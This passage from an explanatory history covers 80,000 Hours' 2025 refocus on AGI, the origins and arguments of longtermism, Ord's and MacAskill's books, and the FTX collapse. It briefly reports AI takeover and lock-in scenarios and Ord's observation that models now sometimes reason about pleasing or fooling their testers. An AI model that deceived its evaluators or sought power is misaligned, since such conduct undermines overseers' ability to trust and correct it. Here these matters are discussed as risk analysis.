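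Another reader, Jamie Harris, had talked to British teenagers about MacAskill's case for the future. Many doubted that the future was on course to be good, and therefore that it was worth saving. Even a well-founded estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't address that doubt.

80,000 Hours had aired doubts about its top priority before. In a podcast episode (80,000 Hours, 2020), it interviewed Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, who supported more work on AI safety but thought the classic arguments for it had received too little scrutiny. In the episode's introduction, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that those arguments had already prompted "lots of career changes".

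### The decision of March 2025

In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would focus its proactive effort on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. The staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years earlier. They also thought there was only a short time to influence its arrival before laws and customs settled, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people to act in time.

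80,000 Hours kept its existing articles online and still planned to publish its general career guide as a book. Its job board continued to list other kinds of work, though with a higher bar. But 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and said it would do little or no research on careers in other causes. Work on pandemics or nuclear war could still qualify if it would help the transition to AGI go well.

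In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours staff denied that their values had changed. Their ranking supports this, since AI had led it for nine years. The new element was an estimate of when AGI might arrive. A careers organisation can cover several causes and return to AI later if AGI is decades away, but not if it is five years away.

A reader called Rocky thought the AI work was valuable but wanted it under a new name. Thirteen years of trust and search-engine rankings had made 80,000 Hours the place where newcomers found a cause that suited them, and Rocky doubted that smaller groups could take over that role. Rocky also argued that if AGI was five years away, the world needed its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they believed about AI.

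A member of staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. The staff member said the main question was what to do with the staff and audience they already had, and that the old site didn't convey how urgent they thought the problem was. The staff member also conceded that the change might put off the traditional audience and so even reduce the organisation's effect on AI. Rocky's proposal would have avoided that danger but would have meant starting again with few readers, and neither side had evidence about which loss would be greater.

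Another reader, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. AI has advanced so fast since then that no sensible threshold would have been crossed. It was still a good request, because an organisation that has rebuilt itself around a forecast will find it hard to decide afterwards what would count as failure. Koehler, replying to a different critic, accepted that it is difficult to stay open to changing one's mind while focusing on one aim enough to achieve it.

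### The current list

In June 2025 the staff revised the ranking to match. As they explained in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), they added the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power, and made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict. They also removed research on priorities and promoting effective altruism, the top two entries of 2014, because it was hard to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves. The list, as it appears in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), has nine entries, from most to least pressing:

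1. AI systems that seek power for themselves
2. People who use AI to seize power or hold on to it
3. Pandemics caused by engineered diseases
4. A group of emerging problems, mostly linked to AI
5. War between great powers
6. Factory farming
7. The suffering of wild animals
8. Disease in poor countries
9. Climate change

The fourth entry groups several newer questions, including the moral status of digital minds, the governance of space and the possibility that competition will lead people to gradually hand control to AI. Todd calls the first three entries nearly tied.

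80,000 Hours orders the list by its best guess at scale, neglectedness and solvability, and is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong somewhere. It says factory farming and global health would rise if it dropped its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects, and global health might come first if it also gave animals no weight. But someone who cares only about people alive today could still put AI and pandemics at the top, provided they expect AGI to transform the world and possibly arrive by 2030. In 2014, giving less weight to future generations was enough to move catastrophic risks down the list.

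The lower half of the ranking is getting less reliable. 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI and warns that its views on them will go out of date, so it is unlikely to notice if one of them becomes more pressing than AI. It also relies on advice from researchers at Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, and at Forethought, which MacAskill set up. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the staff describe surveying specialists and general advisers "who share our values". That is a sensible way to apply a set of values, but agreement among such advisers is weak evidence that an outsider would reach the same ranking.

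### How many careers did it change?

80,000 Hours says in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on the problem. *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reports that 80,000 Hours has tracked thousands of people, across all causes, who significantly changed their career plans because of its research.

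The first figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. According to a 2025 estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, about 600 technical and 500 other researchers work full time on AI safety worldwide. If 80,000 Hours had helped more than 1,000 people into those jobs, and they had stayed, they would make up nearly the whole field. The figure presumably covers a much wider range of work. The organisation's rankings page gives the number of people reducing risks from AI as less than 10,000, which could be up to almost ten times the narrower estimate.

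Reports like these are decent evidence that people read the advice, changed direction and felt that the two were connected. They can't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of 1,000 people would have made the same move anyway, and that half of the others took jobs that equally good applicants would have filled. The number of extra people in the field is then

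1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300.

Even that would be a large number for a field that Hilton estimated at 300 people in 2022. A count of careers doesn't measure whether the people counted made AI safer.

Todd describes in detail the case of Neel Nanda, a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. Nanda had heard of AI safety but hadn't seen it as something he could do. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work inside. He might have got there without the introductions, and Todd naturally chose a success. Nanda had also been sceptical of longtermism, but was persuaded by the danger AGI could pose to people alive today.

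## What does longtermism claim, and why was the word introduced?

Nanda could doubt longtermism and still work on AI safety because the two are separate commitments, and MacAskill wanted a new word partly to distinguish them. Until 2017, people who thought the far future mattered most had no name for their view. They usually described themselves as "people interested in x-risk reduction" (x-risk is short for existential risk). The need for a better term became more urgent because Ord was writing *The Precipice*. He and Carlsmith started discussions about one, and MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

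MacAskill thought the old label was clumsy. It was also a double negative, since it described avoiding something bad, while the aim was to make the future go well. And most people who hear "existential risk" think only of extinction, as Karnofsky did in January 2014.

His other two complaints were that the old label included some people who weren't longtermists and excluded some who were. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century and cheap to prevent may want to prevent it purely for the sake of people alive today. Someone else may care deeply about the next million years but prefer to work on moral values, political institutions or, like the economist Tyler Cowen, faster economic growth.

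Open Philanthropy wrote "long-termist" in 2018, but MacAskill preferred "longtermism" without a hyphen, because "long-termism" looks like the long version of something called "termism."

### From "the most important" to "a key priority"

MacAskill originally defined longtermism as the view that the value of our actions today depends most on how they affect the very long-run future. This definition had a technical flaw. If every charity a donor could support did 1,000 units of good in the far future and between 1 and 10 units this century, nearly all the value would be in the far future, but the donor should choose based on the good done this century, because the charities differ only in that. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues corrected this in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019) by referring to differences in value between actions.

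The bigger problem was that the claim was hard to accept. MacAskill admitted that even people who believed it found it unintuitive. In 2019 he suggested calling it "strong longtermism" and keeping "longtermism" for a weaker view. He pointed out that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important, and feminists say the same of women's rights, but neither group has to say that its cause always comes first. The only movements he could think of that made such a claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism.

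MacAskill's first definition of the weaker view had three parts: people who live in the future matter just as much as people alive today, society currently favours the living, and we should put that right. Some readers objected to the first part because many people care about future generations but don't give them equal weight. MacAskill resisted changing it because, if any weight at all were enough, the definition would include economists who discount wellbeing by about 1.5% a year. At that rate, someone living 1,000 years from now counts for about a three-millionth as much as someone alive today.

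In November 2021 MacAskill settled on the wording he used in *What We Owe the Future*. Longtermists now had to believe only that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key moral priority.

The new definition does not mention equal worth. A person can accept it and still give future people half the weight of living people, or think that spending 1% of the world's income on them would be enough. Because it allows such different views, the definition is hard to disagree with but does little to settle what to prioritize. A donor who wants to put AI risk ahead of malaria because of the far future needs something closer to the strong version.

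Not everyone adopted MacAskill's wording. Ord had preferred to leave the term loosely defined, and *The Precipice* describes an ethic "especially concerned with the impacts of our actions upon the longterm future". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives both versions and treats the question as open. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) use "longtermism" without a qualifier for the strong view, as MacAskill had feared would happen. Critics of "longtermism" may therefore be attacking a claim that many self-described longtermists do not make.

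### The case for the strong version

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote the fullest defence of strong longtermism, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They posted it in September 2019 and revised it heavily in June 2021. They wanted to show that a much wider range of moral views can support conclusions like Bostrom's and Beckstead's.

Greaves (2019) began her June talk, *The Case for Longtermism*, with a simple model. It assumes that humanity will last another million years and counts the next 1,000 as the near future, which makes the far future 999 times as long. When a donor compares two actions, their effects on the far future will determine which is better, unless the difference between those effects in an average far-future year is less than about a thousandth of the difference in an average near-future year.

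That could easily be the case if effects fade, and Greaves said this was why, on some days, she didn't believe the view herself. The paper answers this by looking for "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Extinction is one, and survival may be another. If an action makes the world more likely to enter the better state, its effect lasts as long as the state does.

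The two versions of the paper differ in tone and scope. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill called neglect of the far future "a grave moral error" and wrote that people evaluating actions could often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. In the revision, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) called the neglect "a serious mistake" and kept the advice in milder terms, writing that people can identify the best options by first considering only effects in the far future, which might begin 100 years from now. They also limited their claim to the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to choose. They argued that in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

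To establish this, they only have to show that the best available benefits to the far future are many times larger than the best available benefits to the near future. Suppose no option does more than 1 unit of good in the near future, while one option does 10 units in the far future and no harm before then. The best option overall must be worth at least 10 units, so any option within 10% of it is worth at least 9. At most 1 unit can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future.

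### Lives per $100

For the near future, they use mosquito nets as the benchmark. At $4,000 per life, $100 saves 0.025 lives.

Their estimate for AI starts from a risk of existential catastrophe this century of 0.1%, although experts tend to say 1% to 10%. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The reduction in risk is

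0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one chance in 100,000. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by

0.00001 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻¹²,

or one chance in a trillion. What that is worth depends on how many people would otherwise live.

If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. If it fills the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives, so this scenario accounts for almost all of the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard their main estimate of 10²⁴ as cautious.

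They also recognise that some readers will not want such remote possibilities to decide the matter, so they repeat the calculation with two smaller numbers. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that people never leave the Earth and that digital minds never exist. The table shows the number of lives saved, or an equivalent benefit, per $100.

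| Use of the money | Main estimate (10²⁴ lives) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the restricted estimate, pandemic work is slightly less effective than mosquito nets, and asteroid work is far less effective. Only AI work is still more effective than nets, by a factor of 4,000, so it is the one cause that does not need an enormous future. But that result depends on two judgements that nobody can check. The evidence is weakest for AI, where Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence at all, and strongest for asteroids, which astronomers can count.

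With 10¹⁴ future lives and a 0.1% risk, AI work would save fewer lives per dollar than the nets if $1 billion removed less than 0.00025% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case in which the risk is only 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it. Then $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on nets. They call this combination unreasonable, but concede that others will disagree. They list such estimates among the weakest points of their argument, along with fanaticism and the difficulty of knowing what our actions will do in the long run.

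The same inputs also show how small a future would be enough. AI work and mosquito nets come out equal at

0.025 ÷ 10⁻¹² = 25 billion lives,

which is two and a half centuries' worth at ten billion lives per century. Anyone who accepts the two judgements about AI can ignore the Milky Way.

### What is best and what people ought to do

Philosophers distinguish axiological claims, which are about which outcomes or options are better, from deontic claims, which are about what people ought to do. A person can agree that an option would have the best results and still deny any duty to choose it. Many moral theories allow for this by including side-constraints, which forbid acts such as torture even when the results would be good, and prerogatives, which let people favour their own lives and families to some extent.

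Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is fairly minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

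If the axiological claim is true, the options close to the best are those that do the most for the far future, so people ought to choose them.

The first premise is modest, since hardly anyone agrees with Immanuel Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and most people accept that a war can override the ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries. The argument works best for donors who have already decided how much to give, because switching charities costs them nothing extra. It is less clear about how much anyone should give in total, and Greaves and MacAskill say only that rich societies are nowhere near the limit of what morality could demand.

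Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to a vast number of people can add up to a duty. The $100 spent on AI improves any one future person's prospects by about one part in a trillion, while a mosquito net gives a particular child a much better chance of survival. Greaves and MacAskill answer with cases in which people seem to have a duty even though each beneficiary gains almost nothing, such as voting in an election or fighting for Britain in the Second World War. They concede that nobody in these cases gives up the chance to save many identified people. This is a weakness, because the donor's alternative is to save people who are already alive, even if nobody can name them in advance.

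Longtermists have a better answer to a second objection, which is that any policy that changes the far future also changes who is born, so no particular person can complain that it made them worse off. They can reply that the same is true of climate policy, where most of the expected damage falls on people not yet born, and few would conclude that governments owe those people nothing.

### Making it an academic subject

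Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018. In their 2019 research agenda, Greaves and colleagues praised effective altruists for acting boldly on new ideas, but wrote that many of these ideas were not yet mainstream in universities because they lacked rigorous foundational research. The institute would do some of that research, focusing mainly on longtermism. The agenda left basic questions open, including whether humanity's survival would be good on balance and whether to work on preventing extinction or on smaller, lasting improvements.

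According to the Global Priorities Institute's own history, it held 20 academic workshops, ran a summer fellowship for young researchers and trained economists who went on to leading universities. Greaves later handed over to the economist Eva Vivalt. Open Philanthropy gave the institute two grants totalling about £2.4 million, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

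A funder already committed to AI risk was thus paying for research into whether such commitments made sense. The institute's publications suggest that this did not keep critics out. One of its own philosophers, David Thorstad, published *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* in a leading ethics journal. He also helped to edit the main collection on the subject, *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), published by Oxford University Press. It reprints the case for the strong view alongside essays by supporters and opponents from philosophy, economics, law and other fields. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, now has a separate entry for longtermism. Academics had come to treat the view as worth arguing about, as the institute had intended, though they were far from agreeing on it.

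### Does the word name anything new?

Parfit's argument about extinction dates from 1984, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk from 2002. Concern for distant descendants is far older. The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Native American nations, have a tradition that leaders should consider the next seven generations. If the word "longtermism" is useful, it must be because it brings together ideas that "existential risk" leaves out.

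Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case supports only "minimal longtermism", the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should do much more to reduce existential risks from technology. This could be true even if nothing else reliably improved the far future, and even if the best opportunities ran out once the world was spending 2% of its income on them. Saying that our actions matter most for their effect on those risks would then be as true as saying they matter most for their effect on the far future, and more informative. The word "longtermism" could also do harm by making hopeless projects look as worthwhile as good ones, simply because both concern the far future. Nanda and other writers had made a similar point outside academia in 2022.

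Defenders of the word reply that people can also shape the future through values and institutions, if these become locked in. The 2019 version of the paper gives the example of a world government, which might emerge from a third world war as the United Nations did from the second. Such a government would have no rivals to conquer it, and police and armies run by AI could prevent a revolution. Whoever influenced its constitution might affect people for as long as civilisation lasted. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard argument may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

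Greaves and Tarsney are unconvinced, though they do not rule it out. Huge numbers of people have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and it is not clear what would make an improvement last. They also doubt that faster growth would help much, because living standards and population on Earth must eventually level off, and faster growth would only bring that point closer. They see more promise in settling space and in investing money for later generations of donors to spend, which resembles Hanson's old suggestion.

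Part of the disagreement is about definitions. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, and Greaves and Tarsney point out that never settling space would arguably be one too. The word "longtermism" then adds only the lasting changes that are too small to qualify, such as MacAskill and Assadi's example of a government that makes civilisation 5% worse for ever. Such changes are certainly possible, but nobody has described how to achieve a good one as concretely as astronomers can describe how to find an asteroid.

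AI is the most likely way for values or institutions to become permanent. In their revised paper, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a dictator who develops superintelligent AI before anyone else and leaves power to a machine with the same goals. So even the part of longtermism that goes beyond existential risk is concerned with AI, particularly who controls it and what values it has.

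## What did The Precipice and What We Owe the Future change?

Two books took the case for the far future from philosophy departments and online forums to general readers. Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, is mostly about what could destroy humanity's prospects. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, gives at least as much room to the values that people or machines will live by if civilisation survives.

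### Ord's five grounds

Ord gives five reasons to protect humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe could make people alive today suffer and die. It could also prevent trillions of future people from living good lives. Past generations made enormous sacrifices to build up knowledge and wealth, and people alive today can return the favor only by passing both on. Ord also thinks of humanity as a single agent that, like a person, needs virtues such as prudence. Finally, humans may be the only rational beings in the universe.

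Ord hoped that people with different moral views would arrive at the same priority. The philosopher Theron Pummer, who reviewed *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought they would agree less than Ord supposed. Some people accept the asymmetry that Beckstead attacked, which holds that miserable new lives make the world worse but happy ones don't make it better. They might welcome a peaceful extinction but would still dread a permanent dystopia. Pummer concluded that more moral views support preventing dystopia than preventing extinction, and he thought dystopia made up an unusually large part of the danger from AI. His objection therefore weakens the case for preventing pandemics more than the case for work on AI.

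Ord responds to the asymmetry by arguing that humanity should keep its options open. If later generations become convinced that humanity should end, they can end it peacefully, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Pummer replied that survivors might also become trapped in a terrible future they couldn't escape even by dying out.

### One in six

Readers mostly remember *The Precipice* for a table of Ord's best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The table below compares the main entries with two other sets of figures from a database that Aird (2020) compiled. The first set is the median answers from the 2008 Oxford survey that Beckstead and Shulman had cited, which asked about extinction by 2100. The second comes from James Fodor, who wrote a critical response to Ord.

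| Source of risk | Ord | 2008 survey | Fodor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | – | – |
| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | – |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
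| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | – |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | – | – |
| Total | 1 in 6 | about 1 in 5 | – |

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe on Ord's figures is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 999/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 999/1,000) ≈ 18%,

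which rounds to one in six. (The natural risks are too small to affect the result.) AI accounts for more than half of the total and is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord assumes that humanity will wake up to these risks and act on them. If it carries on as it is, he thinks the total is about twice as high.

### Where the numbers came from

For natural disasters, Ord could use humanity's long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction had been one in 14,000 each year, the chance of lasting that long would have been

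(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006,

less than one in a million. With a yearly risk of one in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second.

AI has no such record, so Ord began with what he took to be the overall expert view, that AI had about a one-in-two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. His total of one in ten then implies that such systems, if built, would have about a one-in-five chance of ending or ruining humanity's future. The one in five is Ord's judgement, based on how hard it seemed to give AI human values.

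Ord told sceptics that a person who puts the risk from AI at 1% is not so far from one who puts it at 10%, since it takes fairly little evidence to move between them. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1% and 1 to 9 at 10%, so moving up takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. But equally modest evidence against the danger would bring Ord's own estimate down from 10% to 1%. AI would then rank below engineered pandemics, though still ten times as dangerous as nuclear war.

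Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found this surprisingly confident. One reader explained that rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of about three at most, so Ord was claiming to have roughly the right order of magnitude. Others disagree with him about the order of magnitude. Fodor's figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, though it covers only one route to catastrophe and he asked readers not to take it very seriously. MacAskill had recently put the total risk this century at about 1%.

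Many other estimates were close to Ord's, but Aird cautioned that the people making them had often talked to each other and seen each other's numbers. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, said he had made up his own 10%. Aird also couldn't tell whether Ord's one in ten included the risk of people deliberately misusing AI that does what they tell it, or whether that risk would add to it. The answer affects how much work is needed on who controls AI.

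### What Ord has revised

In February 2024 Ord reassessed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Countries were no longer heading for the highest emissions scientists had modelled, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. But he thought nuclear war had become a greater risk, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

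Developments on pandemics and AI were mixed. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, when experts had expected at least two. But governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might help more people to make biological weapons. The largest technology companies were now racing each other on AI, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

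One commenter on the forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* estimated that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war was about 9,000 times lower than the figure they attributed to Ord. Another replied that there have been too few wars to rule out much higher probabilities. Both were discussing extinction, but Ord's estimate also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he had in mind game-playing programs that learn to pursue a goal by trial and error. In 2024 he thought it "a big deal" that language models weren't inherently agents, so the scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. By November 2025 he was less reassured. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he explained that companies had gone back to training by trial and error, and that models now sometimes reasoned about how to please or fool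 their testers. He called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now". In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, although his median date for transformative AI was as late as 2038.

### MacAskill and the end of slavery

Where Ord estimates the chance of disaster, MacAskill wants to know which changes of any kind would last. He judges a change by three factors:

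- Significance is how much better or worse the change makes the world, on average, while it lasts.
- Persistence is how long it lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time for which it depends on what someone did, because it would not have come about anyway.

The value of the change is the product of the three. Suppose that a reform makes the world 2 units better each year and lasts 500 years, but that someone else would have brought it in 50 years later. Its contingency is 10%, and the reformers can take credit for

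2 × 500 × 0.1 = 100 units.

If nobody else would ever have done it, they can take credit for all 1,000.

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which looks inevitable in hindsight. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as unalterable. Then, in the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against it, and support spread faster than anyone could have predicted. MacAskill traces their ideas to earlier Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who in 1738 splashed fake blood over slave-owners at a religious meeting.

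MacAskill argues that economic change didn't make abolition inevitable. Slavery was still profitable, and when Britain ended it in most of its colonies, the government paid slave-owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that abolition might well not have happened. If Brown is right, the campaigners' work scores highly on all three factors.

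Other readers thought MacAskill had credited the wrong people. In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser pointed out that MacAskill singles out Lay but doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, called MacAskill's understanding of history "strangely naive".

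Even if Schliesser is right, abolition could still have been contingent, since revolutions and wars can also turn out differently. His criticism matters more for what readers should do next, because if slavery ended largely because enslaved people rebelled and armies fought, changing people's moral views may achieve less than MacAskill hopes. In either case, abolition is less than 200 years old in most of the Americas, so it can't show that a moral change will last a million years.

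### Value lock-in

MacAskill thinks AI could make values last that long. He calls this value lock-in, an event that causes one or a few sets of values to persist for an extremely long time. Past rulers tried this by burning books and killing dissenters, but they died and their successors changed course. A machine can copy itself exactly and needn't die. If advanced AI ran a government, or served a ruler who did, the values it started with might never change. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can still shape but which will soon set.

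This explains why *What We Owe the Future* discusses AI mainly in its chapter on lock-in and leaves the chapter on extinction largely to engineered diseases and war. MacAskill reasons that even if an AI killed everyone, civilisation would carry on under the AI's values, and the disaster would lie in what those values were. He is equally worried about AI that obeys its owners perfectly, because a dictator could use it to rule for ever. Research that only makes AI more obedient would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but could increase the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

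Ord also discusses dystopias, but he and MacAskill differ over what is urgent. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and leave most questions about the best future to a later "Long Reflection". MacAskill also hopes for a long period of reflection, but argues that if values might become fixed within decades, people need to improve them and keep them open to change now. In Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, he calls bad moral views "at least as scary" as pandemics. Under Bostrom's maxipok, a lasting improvement in values counts only if it lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, whereas under MacAskill's formula it counts for its own sake, and even a small improvement can be enormously valuable if it lasts long enough.

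MacAskill's practical advice is cautious. When people don't know what the future will need, he thinks they should do things that seem good under many different assumptions, keep their options open and learn more. His main example is clean energy, which saves lives from air pollution now, limits warming and leaves coal in the ground for survivors who might have to rebuild industry after a collapse. He also recommends protecting moral and cultural diversity, so that no single view becomes dominant too early. He thinks most readers' donations and career choices matter far more than what they buy.

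### August 2022

*What We Owe the Future* received far more publicity than any earlier work on the subject. Within a few weeks, the *New York Times* published an essay by MacAskill, the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of him, and *Time* included him in a cover story on effective altruism. The book became a bestseller. The actor Stephen Fry praised it, and Elon Musk told his more than 100 million Twitter followers that it was "a close match for my philosophy".

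City Journal admired how simply MacAskill wrote and how rigorously he defended his views. Philosophers argued mostly about whether new happy lives make the world better. MacAskill attacks the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that they make no difference. His example is a woman who can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a child who won't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two choices must be equally good, but waiting is clearly better.

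A defender of neutrality can reply that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, but also not exactly as good, so having one of the two children can still be better than having the other. Kieran Setiya, reviewing the book in *Boston Review*, took neutrality seriously and wrote that if it is right, longtermist calculations rest on a mistake. Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote an online textbook on utilitarianism with MacAskill, recommended the book. He has argued that neutrality can't explain why a flourishing utopia is better than a barren rock.

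### The Future Fund

By the time the book was published, MacAskill was also helping to give away Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. They had met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MacAskill had encouraged him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a billionaire. In February 2022, FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* invited applications for projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill was one of its three other team members. The fund promised to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

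The FTX Future Fund began by giving 21 part-time grantmakers budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend largely as they chose, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September its commitments had reached about $160 million. It also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, including its estimate of a 15% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

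In early November FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange couldn't pay because it had been passing billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Projects that had hired people after being promised grants were left without money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million to the bankrupt company's estate.

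### Reputation and argument

On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that if it had misused its customers' money, Bankman-Fried had betrayed them and the movement. He reposted passages from *What We Owe the Future* against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Two months earlier, Karnofsky had warned that trying to maximise any single thing is dangerous, and that effective altruism depended on its members being too moderate to do it wholeheartedly. Lawyers hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. But years before, some of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had complained to leaders of the movement about his conduct.

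The word "longtermism" lost more favour than the causes it stood for. Three months after millions of people first came across it, they were reading that the view's richest supporter was suspected of crimes. Open Philanthropy dropped the word from its programme's name in 2023. It's hard to know how much of this was due to FTX, because some people working on AI had already argued in the spring of 2022 that "existential risk" was clearer and more persuasive.

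None of this changes the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or whether the lives of future people count. But Tyler Cowen saw the collapse as evidence about the judgement of the people running the Future Fund, who claimed to be good at spotting threats to humanity's existence yet missed the threat to the fund's own. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts missed it too, and detecting fraud is a different skill from forecasting technology. Still, Ord's figure for AI rests on judgement, so readers have some reason to care how good his circle's judgement is.

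A more direct link between the argument and the fraud would be Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. In March 2022 Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

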